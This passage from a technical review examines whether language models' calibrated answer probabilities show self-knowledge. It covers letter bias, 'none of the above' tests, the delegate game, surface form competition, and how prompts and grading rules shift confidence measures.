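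A model that relies on a cue to be calibrated stops being calibrated when the cue becomes more or less reliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3 percent of the full Ukrainian exam right without seeing the questions. After the filtering, it got 20.4 percent of the remaining items right and 80.0 percent of a sample of the removed items. A constant confidence of 0.38 would have been about right for the whole exam, but 18 points too high for the remaining items and 42 points too low for the sample of removed items.

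Letter preferences work in the same way. Suppose A is right on 40 percent of a test's questions and each other letter on 20 percent. A model that has learned only these frequencies can give A a probability of 0.40 and each other letter 0.20. Its ECE is then zero, but so is its resolution, because it gives the same probabilities for every question. Shuffling the options makes A right only 25 percent of the time and raises the ECE to 0.15. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came close to relying on letter preference alone when it took the Ukrainian exam without seeing the questions. It chose A for 92 percent of the items and got 29.2 percent right, almost entirely because A was the right answer for 29 percent of them.

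When the options are shuffled, an option's letter is unrelated to whether it is correct, so any preference for one letter distorts the probabilities. The size of the distortion depends on how sure the model is. Suppose only two options are plausible, and a bias doubles the weight of whichever option is labeled A.

| Unbiased probability of A | Unbiased probability of C | A with the bias | C with the bias |
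|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

If the unbiased probabilities are calibrated, the bias makes the model 17 points overconfident in the first row and 16 points underconfident in the second, but has little effect in the third. Ok and colleagues found a related pattern in real models, where reordering the options changed answers mostly when the two most probable options had similar probabilities. A letter bias should therefore do less harm as models become more confident in their answers.

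The first two rows also show how a letter bias can be hard to see in a calibration chart. The model is overconfident when it chooses A and underconfident when it chooses C, and these errors partly cancel when the answers fall into the same bin. A separate chart for each letter would show the errors.

### How far real models are from the guesser

One may object that the guesser is irrelevant, because no one would mistake a model that gets most of MMLU right for one that knows nothing. That is correct, and we can say how much a calibrated model must know. For a perfectly calibrated model with accuracy a on shuffled four-option questions, resolution is at least

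(4/3) × (a − 0.25)²

and at most a − 0.25. The averager is at the lower limit, because its confidence never varies and it spreads the remaining probability evenly. The sorter is at the upper limit.

The base version of GPT-4 got 86.4 percent of MMLU right. If it was perfectly calibrated, its resolution was between 0.50 and 0.61, out of a possible 0.75. GPT-5 Mini got 49.2 percent right when it saw only the options, without the questions. Under the same assumption, its resolution would be between 0.08 and 0.24. Even 0.24 is less than half of GPT-4's minimum, so clues in the options are very unlikely to explain most of strong models' performance on this test.

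High accuracy rules out the guesser, but not the averager. To rule out the averager, we need to know whether confidence varies with the chance of being right. A chart of preferred answers can show this if its points are spread along the diagonal, because the averager would have only one point. A chart that pools all the options is less useful, since even the averager would have two points, at 0.125 and 0.625. The AUROC tests this relationship directly, and the chat models that Plaut and colleagues studied were generally more confident when they were right, even though they were badly calibrated.

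## Whether calibrated letters show that a model knows what it knows

Kadavath and colleagues treated calibration as a first step toward self-knowledge, which here means information in a model about whether it, in particular, will answer a question correctly. Getting from calibrated letters to self-knowledge that a model can act on takes four claims:

- The model's letter probabilities match how often the letters are right.
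- The model therefore has information about which answers are right.
- That information concerns its own knowledge, and not only how hard the question is for anyone.
- The model can use the information for something besides picking a letter.

For large base models answering benchmark questions, the evidence for the first two claims is good. Models also seem to have a little information specifically about their own knowledge, but they make limited use of it. None of the studies below tests all four claims on the same model. Calibrated letters are typical of base models, while most tests of how models use their confidence involve post-trained ones.

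### Comparing options and judging them

Calibration alone doesn't show that a model has information about which answers are right, since a model that guesses at random can be calibrated. The model's confidence must also be higher on right answers than on wrong ones. How well confidence separates the two, measured by AUROC (where 0.5 is chance), seems to depend on the wrong options. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o hard factual questions from SimpleQA, each with four numbered options, and measured an AUROC of 0.90. But one option was always unrelated to the right answer, such as "Golden Gate" for the winner of an engineering award. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used GPQA and a version of SimpleQA with more plausible wrong options, and found AUROCs between 0.5 and 0.75.

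Kadavath and colleagues themselves raised a deeper objection, that lettered questions require only relative weights for the options. The softmax gives the same normalized probabilities if the same number is added to every letter's logit. A list on which every option looks plausible can therefore get the same probabilities as one on which every option looks wrong. If we delete Ganymede from the earlier question about the largest moon and the other logits stay the same, the normalized probability of Titan rises from 0.30 to 0.75, although every remaining option is wrong.

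"None of the above" tests whether a model can reject a whole list, and Kadavath and colleagues' models lost both accuracy and calibration when it replaced an option. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, found the same loss of accuracy in 28 later models, which reasoned in writing before answering. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer on MMLU, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 90.8 to 65.7 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90.1 to 60.3 percent. Replacing a wrong answer made little difference. GPT-4o mini's confidence fell by only about three percentage points on average when "none of the above" was right. Some of the loss may come from unsuitable questions, because GPT-4o chose which ones to alter and people agreed with its choices only 72.4 percent of the time. Unfamiliarity with the option probably contributes too, since only 2.5 percent of the original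 MMLU questions include it. Further training raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's accuracy from 28.5 to 57.7 percent when "none of the above" was right but lowered it from 64.1 to 54.7 percent when that option was wrong, so the model had at least partly learned just to pick the option more often.

In their other test, Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one from each BIG-bench question and showed the model each separately as a "proposed answer". The model then chose between "(A) True" and "(B) False". Its probability for "True", or P(True), doesn't have to add up to 1 across the answers to a question, so the model can reject them all. The 52-billion-parameter base model was well calibrated except near 0 and 1, where it was overconfident.

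This answers the objection about relative weights well, because a model that could only rank options against each other would have no basis for judging one alone. The test is still fairly easy, since people wrote the options and a randomly chosen wrong one may be obviously wrong. Judging answers that the model has written itself is harder. The overconfidence near 0 and 1 also matters, because users would be most likely to accept those judgments without checking.

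A model can judge single answers well and still misuse "none of the above", because choosing that option correctly requires rejecting every other answer on the list. If a model assigns a 90 percent probability to each of three options being wrong, and its errors are independent, it should assign only 73 percent to all three being wrong. It also has to choose an option it has rarely seen as the right one. The true/false result suggests that large base models have information about individual answers, and the "none of the above" result suggests that they don't always use it when choosing a letter.

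### Difficulty or self-knowledge

A model could have all this information without knowing anything about itself. Some questions are easy for nearly everyone, and a model that recognizes them will be confident and right. An observer who had never seen the model could also predict that it would answer those questions correctly.

Kadavath and colleagues trained models to give an "I know" score, the probability that they will answer a question correctly. For each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without answer options, the model wrote 30 answers. The researchers then trained an additional output to predict, from the question alone, what share of those answers were right. On new trivia questions, the 52-billion-parameter model's scores were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

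The score also responded to information in the prompt. The model's score was 18 percent when it was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The score rose to 78 percent when the researchers put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, so it isn't a fixed rating of how obscure a question is. Still, anyone who saw the article could predict that it made the question easier.

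A better test compares two models with different knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues pretrained two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. They trained model A on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and model B on one pass through the same dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They then trained each model to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, and compared these predictions on questions that only one of the models answered correctly.

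| Average "I know" score | 650 questions only A got right | 826 questions only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| Model B | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model had higher scores on the questions it got right. This is evidence of information specific to the model, because scores that reflected only difficulty common to both models would be higher on the same group of questions for both. But the differences are only 0.055 for A and 0.068 for B. Model A's average score was 0.463 on questions it got right and 0.408 on ones it got wrong, so the scores would be of little use for deciding which of these questions to trust it with.

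The result also doesn't show that a model has better access to its own knowledge than an observer has. A model may have learned from its training examples that it does well on, say, geography, but another model could learn that from the same examples. Kadavath and colleagues tested this by training two models, A and B, to predict their own and each other's success. For A's answers, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model made the prediction. For B's answers, it was 0.872 when B made the prediction and 0.846 when A did. On average, the AUROC was about 0.013 higher when a model predicted its own success.

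### Later comparisons between models

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) ran a larger version of this experiment and concluded that models have little or no special knowledge of their own correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B to predict, from an MMLU question alone, whether each model would answer it correctly. Llama predicted its own success with 77.6 percent accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2 percent.

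These accuracies say little about self-knowledge, because Llama gets about 78 percent of MMLU right. Predicting success every time would do just as well. The AUROCs are more informative:

| Model making the prediction | Predicting Qwen | Predicting Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen was the better predictor of both models. Averaging the two columns removes this general advantage and leaves an advantage of about 0.012 AUROC for predicting one's own success, nearly the same as in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment. The same calculation gives 0.005 and 0.009 for two pairs of smaller models in the paper. With about 3,500 test questions, chance could move each AUROC by about 0.01, so the true advantage may be zero and is unlikely to be large.

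When the predictors could also see the answer, general ability mattered more. Qwen judged Llama's answers with 84.4 percent accuracy, compared with 80.7 percent for Llama itself. For checking whether an answer is right, a stronger model would be better than the model that wrote it.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-knowledge because models tend to succeed on the same questions. In their factual tests, pairs of models agreed in this way about 80 percent of the time, so a signal in one model about its own success would also predict the other's. Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a model's success from its own internal activations or from those of another model that had read the same question. Over the full set of questions, a model's own activations had no consistent advantage.

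The researchers then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, probes that used a model's own activations had a higher AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, by 0.015 to 0.034. They had no advantage on mathematics questions. One plausible reason is that models store different facts, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends mostly on its structure, which any model can detect.

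This is the best evidence for self-knowledge in the sense used here, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. Choosing questions on which the models disagree puts the other model's activations at a disadvantage, because any signal they contain about that model's own success now predicts the opposite of the tested model's result. The tests also used open answers and trained probes, so they show that some models contain private information about their success, but not that this information affects their letter probabilities.

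Evidence about behavior other than answering questions supports the same conclusion. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models predicted their own behavior no better from their own record than from another model's. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from a model's record had a correlation of 0.28 with what the model did, compared with 0.19 for the model's own predictions from that record.

### What a trained score learns

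A model that learns to predict its own accuracy may do so by measuring how strongly it favors one option. In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with this probability (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73 on new topics.

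The researchers also measured how concentrated each model's probabilities were, whether or not the favorite was right. With M options and probabilities p(i),

concentration = 1 − H / ln M, where H = −Σ p(i) ln p(i)

The concentration is 0 if all options are equally probable and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of three others, including the right one. A perfect prediction of the model's accuracy would be 0.01, but the concentration is 0.88.

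On medical questions about new topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained score correlated at 0.94 with concentration and 0.81 with accuracy. The score was often high when the model was consistently wrong. On new arithmetic questions, which closely resembled the training questions, the correlation with accuracy was 0.99. Across the tests, scores followed accuracy more closely on questions similar to the training data and concentration more closely on unfamiliar ones.

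Concentration is a form of self-knowledge because it describes the model's own preferences, and it is useful because a well-trained model's strong preferences are usually right. But it contains no more information about the answer than the letter probabilities do. When a calibrated model gives a letter a probability of 0.97, it will be wrong about three times in a hundred, and a score based on concentration can't identify which ones. The extra accuracy near the training data seems to come from the model having learned its track record there, which another model could also learn.

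### The delegate game

Whether a model can use its confidence for anything else is a separate question, which the delegate game tests without asking the model to report that confidence. The model first answers every question in an ordinary test. In the game, it sees a record of a teammate's answers to other questions, then answers each question itself or passes it to the teammate. The team's goal is to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should keep the ones it expects to get right.

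*Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, an interim report on the game, compared 11 models on GPQA, which has lettered options, and SimpleQA, which asks for short answers. Eight models were more accurate on the GPQA questions they kept than chance would explain, but only two passed this test on SimpleQA. Because the two sets differ in both subject and format, the researchers added a short-answer GPQA and a multiple-choice SimpleQA. Several models that had failed the test on SimpleQA passed it on the multiple-choice version, and far fewer passed it on GPQA when the options were removed.

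The models seemed to need a list of options to identify which questions they could answer correctly. However, the accuracy gain also depends on whether a model gives the same answers in the game as in the test. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right in the test. In the game, it keeps 40 questions, 28 of which it got right in the test, and passes the other 60. If it repeats its test answers, its accuracy on the questions it keeps is 70 percent, a gain of 20 percentage points.

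Now suppose the model is unsure of some answers and changes them in the game. If eight right answers become wrong, its accuracy falls to 20 out of 40 and the gain disappears. This is a particular risk with short-answer questions, because a new guess at an obscure fact is almost never right. With four options, a random guess is right a quarter of the time, so some changes help. If four wrong answers also became right, the model would still have a gain of ten points, even though its decisions about which answers to keep would be no better.

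The interim report therefore also used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which compares each decision with whether the model was right in the original test. It is 1 if the model keeps exactly the questions it got right, and 0 if its decisions are unrelated to whether it was right. In the example it is 0.33, however many answers the model later changes. By this measure, most models showed some ability on all four sets, and format mattered much less. The highest value was 0.32, so the example, with 70 percent right on the questions kept and 37 percent on those passed, gives a fair idea of the best performance.

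The correlation doesn't isolate self-knowledge as well as the report suggests, because it also depends on how often a model passes. If the model in the example had passed on only five of the 100 questions, its correlation could have been at most 0.23, even if it had got all five wrong. Some models kept far too many questions and others far too few, so a low correlation may partly reflect a poor threshold for passing.

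Ackerman's paper, the fuller account of this work, includes newer models and controls for features such as a question's topic and length, which a model could use to guess its difficulty. With these controls, the highest correlation was 0.3. Neither format nor type of question made a statistically significant difference, although the result for format (p = 0.08) doesn't rule out a modest effect. Newer models generally did better, but GPT-5 passed very few questions and Claude Opus 4.1 was also disappointing. Both date from August 2025, so the study doesn't cover the stronger models released since.

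On the game's lettered questions, most models for which Ackerman had letter probabilities were more likely to pass when those probabilities had been spread out in the original test. The correlation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model, higher than the correlation with right answers. This makes sense because a model can follow its confidence closely even when that confidence predicts poorly whether its answer is right.

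Models also followed misleading cues. Several passed factual questions to their teammate more often when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its teammate got more right together than the better of the two would have alone, by 5.4 percentage points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. The other models would have done at least as well by always answering or always passing.

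### Declining to answer

The strongest evidence that models use their confidence comes from Kumaran and colleagues. They had GPT-4o answer the numbered SimpleQA questions, then asked it the same questions again with a fifth option, to decline. They adjusted its original probabilities with a temperature and used the resulting confidence to predict when it would decline. Confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor as the alternatives, which included the question's wording and how often GPT-4o answered correctly when the options were shuffled. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77 percent.

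They also changed Gemma 3 27B's confidence directly. They measured the average difference between its internal activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model read new questions. Gemma declined 66.5 percent of the time when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0 percent when they raised it. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlations in the delegate game.

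But declining was the fifth item on the same numbered list. It shared probability with the other options, so Gemma could decline simply because no answer had a strong lead. This requires only the relative weights that calibrated letters already require. The researchers had also defined high confidence as a large lead over the option to decline, so adding this difference could be expected to make Gemma decline less. The delegate game is some evidence against this simple explanation, because some models still succeeded when they only chose between answering and passing, without giving an answer.

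GPT-4o also made poor use of its option probabilities when deciding which questions to decline. It declined 56.6 percent of them, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1 percent, compared with 63.7 percent when it had to answer everything. If confidence is roughly normally distributed among both right and wrong answers, the probabilities' AUROC of 0.90 implies that answering only the 43 percent of questions with the highest confidence would have given an accuracy of about 94 percent.

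### Using a signal and representing it

Some researchers would not call any of this self-knowledge. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection in the strong sense requires two things. A model's report must depend on internal states that no one could infer from the input alone, and the model must represent something about those states, such as that it guessed its answer. A program that prints a warning whenever an internal number passes a threshold meets the first requirement but not necessarily the second.

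Researchers tested whether four models could detect alterations to their activations. The models often reported an alteration when only the prompt was unusual. They could detect that something was unusual, but could not reliably identify a change to their internal states.

Letter probabilities raise the same problem. They depend on a model's internal states, and a model may hand off a question because its probabilities are spread out, without representing that it is unsure. This may not matter for deciding when to trust a model, since a reliable signal is useful either way. But "knows what it knows" in Singh and colleagues' sense is a much stronger claim than calibration, and neither the trained scores nor the delegate game establishes it.

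## Why the same reading fails on answers the model writes itself

When a model answers in its own words, the closest equivalent of a letter probability is the answer-string probability, the probability of the exact words it wrote. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to complete answers when someone asks who the first president of the United States was:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Washington | 0.35 |
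| George Washington | 0.30 |
| It was George Washington | 0.10 |
| George Washington, the first US president | 0.05 |
| John Adams | 0.20 |

The most likely string has a probability of 0.35, but the four strings that name Washington have a combined probability of 0.80. If the model is right on 80 percent of questions like this one, using the probability of its answer string as its confidence makes it look underconfident by 45 percentage points.

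A simple correction can't fix this, because the number of wordings differs from question to question. Suppose another question asks for the year Washington took office, and the model gives "1789" a probability of 0.60 and splits the rest among other years. A year has only one natural wording, so "1789" gets a higher string probability than "Washington", even though the model is less likely to be right about the year. Temperature scaling and similar adjustments keep the order of the confidences, so the less reliable answer would still rank first.

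The number of wordings can change which answer ranks first. If the model divided Washington's 0.80 equally among five wordings, each would get 0.16, and "John Adams" would be the most likely string.

### Surface form competition

Holtzman, West and colleagues named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). A model's probabilities add up to 1, so different wordings of one answer take probability from each other. This also affects multiple-choice questions under cloze scoring, which uses the probability of each option's text instead of its letter. In one of their examples, a person wants to submerge himself in water, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option, but it loses probability to "Bathtub", which isn't on the list. In another, GPT-3 preferred "USA" to "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America,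 but preferred "Canada" when "USA" was replaced with "U.S. of A."

Their remedy is to divide an option's probability after the question by its probability after a short generic phrase:

score(y) = P(y | question) / P(y | generic phrase)

The score divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a generic phrase. For the question "The bar closed because", the generic phrase is just "because". A rare wording is improbable after both, so its rarity largely cancels. On 16 sets of questions, this score gave the highest accuracy, or tied for it, on at least 62 percent of the sets for every size of GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the largest GPT-3, it raised accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, from 33.2 to 58.0 percent. The score helps to choose an option, but it can exceed 1, so we can't read it as the chance that the choice is right.

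To test whether competing wordings were the cause, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA, a test of cause and effect. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", rather than "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because", so the scored words were the same for every option. In the original order, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log probability from about −16 to −20, which makes the answer about 55 times less likely if these are natural logarithms. In the reversed order, both versions scored about −12.

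That example shows the mechanism clearly, but the accuracy figures are less convincing. Across eight model sizes, choosing by raw probability was only 0.7 points more accurate on average after the reversal, and the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell from 85.2 to 83.6 percent. The reversed sentences are less natural, which may have hidden some of the benefit.

*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by adding up the probability of all unlisted synonyms of the options. If "Washington" and "John Adams" were the only options in the first table, the total would be 0.45. Competition can't change the model's choice if the strings outside the list have less total probability than the gap between the top two options. Here the gap is 0.15, so competition could change the choice.

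Even when this condition makes the choice of answer safe, the probability of a single wording can understate the model's confidence in that answer. Suppose "Washington" had a probability of 0.60, its other wordings 0.25 and "John Adams" 0.15. The gap between "Washington" and "John Adams" would be 0.45, so the choice would be safe, but 0.60 would still understate the 0.85 that the model gives to Washington across all wordings.

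### Longer answers

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers low scores. The geometric mean avoids this but can hide uncertainty. Suppose a model writes a seven-token sentence about the capital of a country. It gives the name of the city a probability of 0.50 and each of the other six tokens 0.99. Multiplying gives 0.47, close to the chance that the city is right, while the geometric mean is 0.90. If the model had written only the city's name, both scores would have been 0.50. But the product can be too low for a reliable answer if the model gives the city a high probability and could phrase the sentence in many ways.

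Neither method is better on every benchmark, even for choosing between answers. With the largest GPT-3, Holtzman and colleagues measured an accuracy of 57.6 percent on HellaSwag using raw probability and 77.2 percent using the average log probability per token. On the easier part of ARC, raw probability was more accurate, at 73.5 percent compared with 67.0 percent.

### No right answer on the list, or several

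Normalized letter probabilities add up to 1 over a list that contains the right answer. A researcher can collect several open answers from a model and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, but those answers may all be wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, with an instruction to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong. Their rescaled probabilities would average one third, but the share of right answers would be zero.

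A blind guess is also much less likely to be right when the model writes the answer itself. The chance is 25 percent on a four-option question but about 0.3 percent on a birthday. The accuracy of the sorter, the imaginary model that has learned half the answers and guesses the rest, would fall from 62.5 percent on four-option questions to just over 50 percent on birthdays. A model that still gave a pure guess a confidence of 0.25 on birthdays would be overconfident by a factor of about 90.

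Guessing does work on some open questions. Kadavath and colleagues give an example from the researcher Owain Evans, which asks for a composite integer (a product of smaller whole numbers) between 1 and 100. A random integer in that range would be right about three times in four. The chance of guessing correctly depends on the share of plausible answers that are right, which on an open question can range from one in thousands to nearly all.

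A model that divides its probability among several right answers also looks less sure than it should. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* gives the example of a model that, when asked for an over-the-counter headache drug, sometimes answers acetaminophen and sometimes ibuprofen. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't help, because the two drugs are different answers.

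The researchers built a benchmark called MACE to measure the effect. It has 12,000 questions on six subjects, including awards, rivers and political offices, each with one, two, four or six right answers. Questions with different numbers of right answers use the same templates, so they should be similar in other respects. The figures for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 chat model are percentages. "Agreement" means the average confidence from comparing sampled answers.

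| Right answers per question | Accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.0 | 51.3 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 48.9 |
| 4 | 59.9 | 40.2 |
| 6 | 61.7 | 35.9 |

Average agreement is close to accuracy on questions with one right answer but 26 points below it on questions with six. Agreement also separates correct answers from incorrect ones less well when a test mixes the four kinds of question, with an AUROC of 0.753 compared with 0.802 on questions with one right answer. Agreement fell by 15.4 points in the 70-billion-parameter model but only 5.6 in the 8-billion-parameter version, probably because the larger model has learned more of the right answers and alternates between them.

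Adding up the string probabilities of all the sampled answers raised the AUROC on the mixed questions slightly, to 0.767. This method treats a model as confident if it has a few strong candidate answers, whether or not they agree.

### Deciding what counts as right

Grading an open answer requires a rule for comparing its text with a reference, whereas a lettered test needs only an answer key. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) graded the answers of five post-trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters under two rules. The lenient rule accepted an answer if it contained the reference or the reference contained it. The strict rule required an exact match, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and spacing.

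On questions from TriviaQA, MMLU and the science dataset SciQ, average accuracy was 49.3 percent under the lenient rule and 38.7 percent under the strict one. A confidence score that matched accuracy under the lenient rule would therefore be almost 11 points too high under the strict rule, although the model and its answers were the same. On TruthfulQA, whose reference answers are often whole sentences, every model scored below 5 percent under the exact-match rule.

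Both rules misgrade some answers. If the reference is "John Quincy Adams", the lenient rule accepts "Adams", which could also mean his father, while the strict rule rejects "President John Quincy Adams". An open-answer calibration score measures how well the model's confidence matches the rule's grades, so it reflects grading errors as well as the model's own.

### The same answer after different prompts

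Kim and Kang's main experiment shows how much an answer's token probabilities depend on the text before it. They asked each model for a short guess and a probability that the guess was right. Keeping the guess and its grade fixed, they then placed the guess after other prompts and measured the geometric mean of its token probabilities each time. They tested five models on four sets of questions, giving 20 combinations. None of the questions, including those from MMLU, came with options.

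| Text before the answer | Average token confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question and "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| The prompt that produced the answer | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |

The average ECE hardly changed, because the errors switched direction. Average confidence was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, but above accuracy in all 20 after the original prompt. The ECE of a single combination changed by 0.287 on average, ignoring whether it rose or fell.

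The rise in AUROC, seen in all 20 combinations, is more important. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so the prompts must have changed that order. After the bare question, confidence was only slightly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under the other prompt, the same models' confidence in the same answers would look fairly informative.

Most of the change came from an instruction to give only a short guess, which raised average confidence to 0.562 and the AUROC to 0.722. Moving "Answer:" from the end of the question to the start of the model's reply had little effect, and asking for a probability as well as a guess barely affected the ranking. Raw letter probabilities have a similar problem, since they are low when the model may begin with something other than a letter. After a bare question, a chat model might well start with a full sentence,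 and its chance of doing so probably varies between questions for reasons unrelated to whether it knows the answer.

Some of the rise in confidence is a selection effect. The models always picked the most probable next token, so an answer tends to have a high probability after the prompt that produced it. Kim and Kang checked this by collecting a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction. The two sets had almost the same average confidence after the bare question, but after the original prompt, which had produced the first set, the first set scored 0.187 higher. Selection can't explain the whole change in ranking, though, because the AUROC of the second set also rose, from 0.573 after the bare question to 0.730 after the original prompt, which had not produced those answers.

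The effect was at least as large in four bigger post-trained models, including one with 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, where AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 combinations. But three of the five base models followed the format so rarely that the researchers had to discard most of their answers. We therefore can't conclude much about base models, whose letter probabilities are the best calibrated.

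The usual fix, a correction learned from graded answers, didn't work when moved from one prompt to the other. After the original prompt, a correction fitted after the bare question had a Brier score 0.149 or 0.049 higher, depending on the method, than one fitted after the original prompt. The larger increase took the score from 0.170 to about 0.32, which is worse than the 0.25 from always stating 0.5.

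Kim and Kang repeated the test with lettered options on SciQ and MMLU. For four of the five models, the ECE changed by 0.057 or less. For Qwen3.5-9B, it changed by 0.343 on SciQ and 0.148 on MMLU. The stability of the other four does not show that the letters made the difference, because the simpler lettered prompt already told the model to give only a letter. The fair comparison is with open answers after the short-guess instruction. The table gives the average size of the change when the researchers moved the answer from the simpler prompt to the one that produced it.

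| Format and simpler prompt | Change in ECE | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Open answer, bare question | 0.287 | 0.189 |
| Open answer, short-guess instruction | 0.113 | 0.050 |
| Lettered, letter-only instruction | 0.071 | 0.043 |

Much of the apparent advantage of letters therefore comes from the instruction. Without Qwen3.5-9B, ECE for lettered questions changed by only 0.027, so letters probably make the level of confidence more stable, but their effect on the ranking seems small.

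Asking the model to state its confidence avoids token probabilities, but the answer's wording still affects the result. TriviaQA accepts several names for many answers, and Kim and Kang had the models rate two correct names for the same answer. The models' stated confidence was 11 points higher on average for the standard name than for the first alternative listed, but only about 6 points higher for a right answer than for a plausible wrong one.

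### Free answers and supplied candidates

A more direct way to find out what a list contributes is to ask the same questions with and without one. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, did this with nine post-trained models. Each model first answered in its own words and stated its confidence. It then saw the right answer among three wrong ones, which GPT-4o mini had written, and did the same. The idea came from psychology, where people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives. These are some of the results on SimpleQA, the hardest of the three sets of questions:

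| Model | Accuracy, free | Accuracy, list | ECE, free | ECE, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 73.4% | 0.450 | 0.037 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20.4% | 65.4% | 0.612 | 0.165 |
| Llama 3 70B | 12.7% | 55.8% | 0.760 | 0.239 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.8% | 44.0% | 0.810 | 0.361 |

The ECE fell sharply for every model, but mostly because the models were right more often. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By this estimate, GPT-4o's average confidence was about 0.80 without the list of alternatives and 0.77 with it. GPT-4 Turbo's was 0.82 both times, and the smaller Llama model's fell from 0.86 to 0.80. Since the models stayed about as confident as before on questions that had become much easier, the lower ECE is poor evidence that seeing alternatives made them doubt their answers.

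Lucky guesses explain only part of the gain in accuracy. If GPT-4o had answered the same 35.1 percent of questions correctly and guessed on the rest, it would have reached 51 percent. The remaining gain must come from recognizing answers it couldn't produce or from ruling out wrong options, and we can't tell how much of it depends on how plausible GPT-4o mini made those options.

The results on FaVIQ, a moderately difficult set, were similar. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.2 to 81.4 percent, and its ECE fell from 0.315 to 0.036. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4o was already right 89.7 percent of the time, the list raised accuracy to 95.6 percent but also raised the ECE from 0.071 to 0.083. Chhikara suggests that the list inflated GPT-4o's confidence, but overconfidence can explain only part of the ECE. It can't add more than the share of wrong answers, which was under 0.045, so at least 0.038 must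 have come from underconfidence.

Another comparison uses token probabilities without showing the model the list. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's internal states in words. The target model had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle received the target's activations and had to name the word.

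In the free-text condition, the oracle wrote an answer, and its confidence was the probability of the answer word. In the forced-choice condition, the researchers computed the probability of each of 20 candidate words as the answer and rescaled the 20 probabilities to add up to 1. Each column of the table gives the free-text figure first, then the forced-choice figure.

| Oracle | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
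|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.414, 0.646 | 0.255, 0.078 | 0.840, 0.940 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.234, 0.533 | 0.131, 0.080 | 0.835, 0.936 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.217, 0.590 | 0.037, 0.090 | 0.666, 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.433, 0.550 | 0.151, 0.131 | 0.905, 0.959 |

Forced choice improved accuracy and discrimination for all four oracles. A random guess among 20 words is right only 5 percent of the time, so lucky guesses explain little of the improvement. Calibration improved less consistently, and for Gemma 2 9B the ECE more than doubled. That oracle's free-text confidence had a low ECE but an AUROC of only 0.666, so it roughly matched accuracy on average but was a weak guide to which answers were correct.

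In almost every wrong free-text answer, the oracle named none of the 20 candidates and wrote "secret", "password", "yes" or nothing at all. On the same samples, forced choice picked the right word a third to a half of the time. Torrielli and colleagues attribute this to surface form competition, but "secret" is a generic reply that takes probability from every specific answer, not another way of writing a hidden word such as "blue". Holtzman and colleagues noticed the same thing with replies such as "I don't know". Restricting the answers to a list removes both generic replies and alternative wordings, but this is useful only if someone can write the list in advance.

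### Why calibrated prediction still produces false answers

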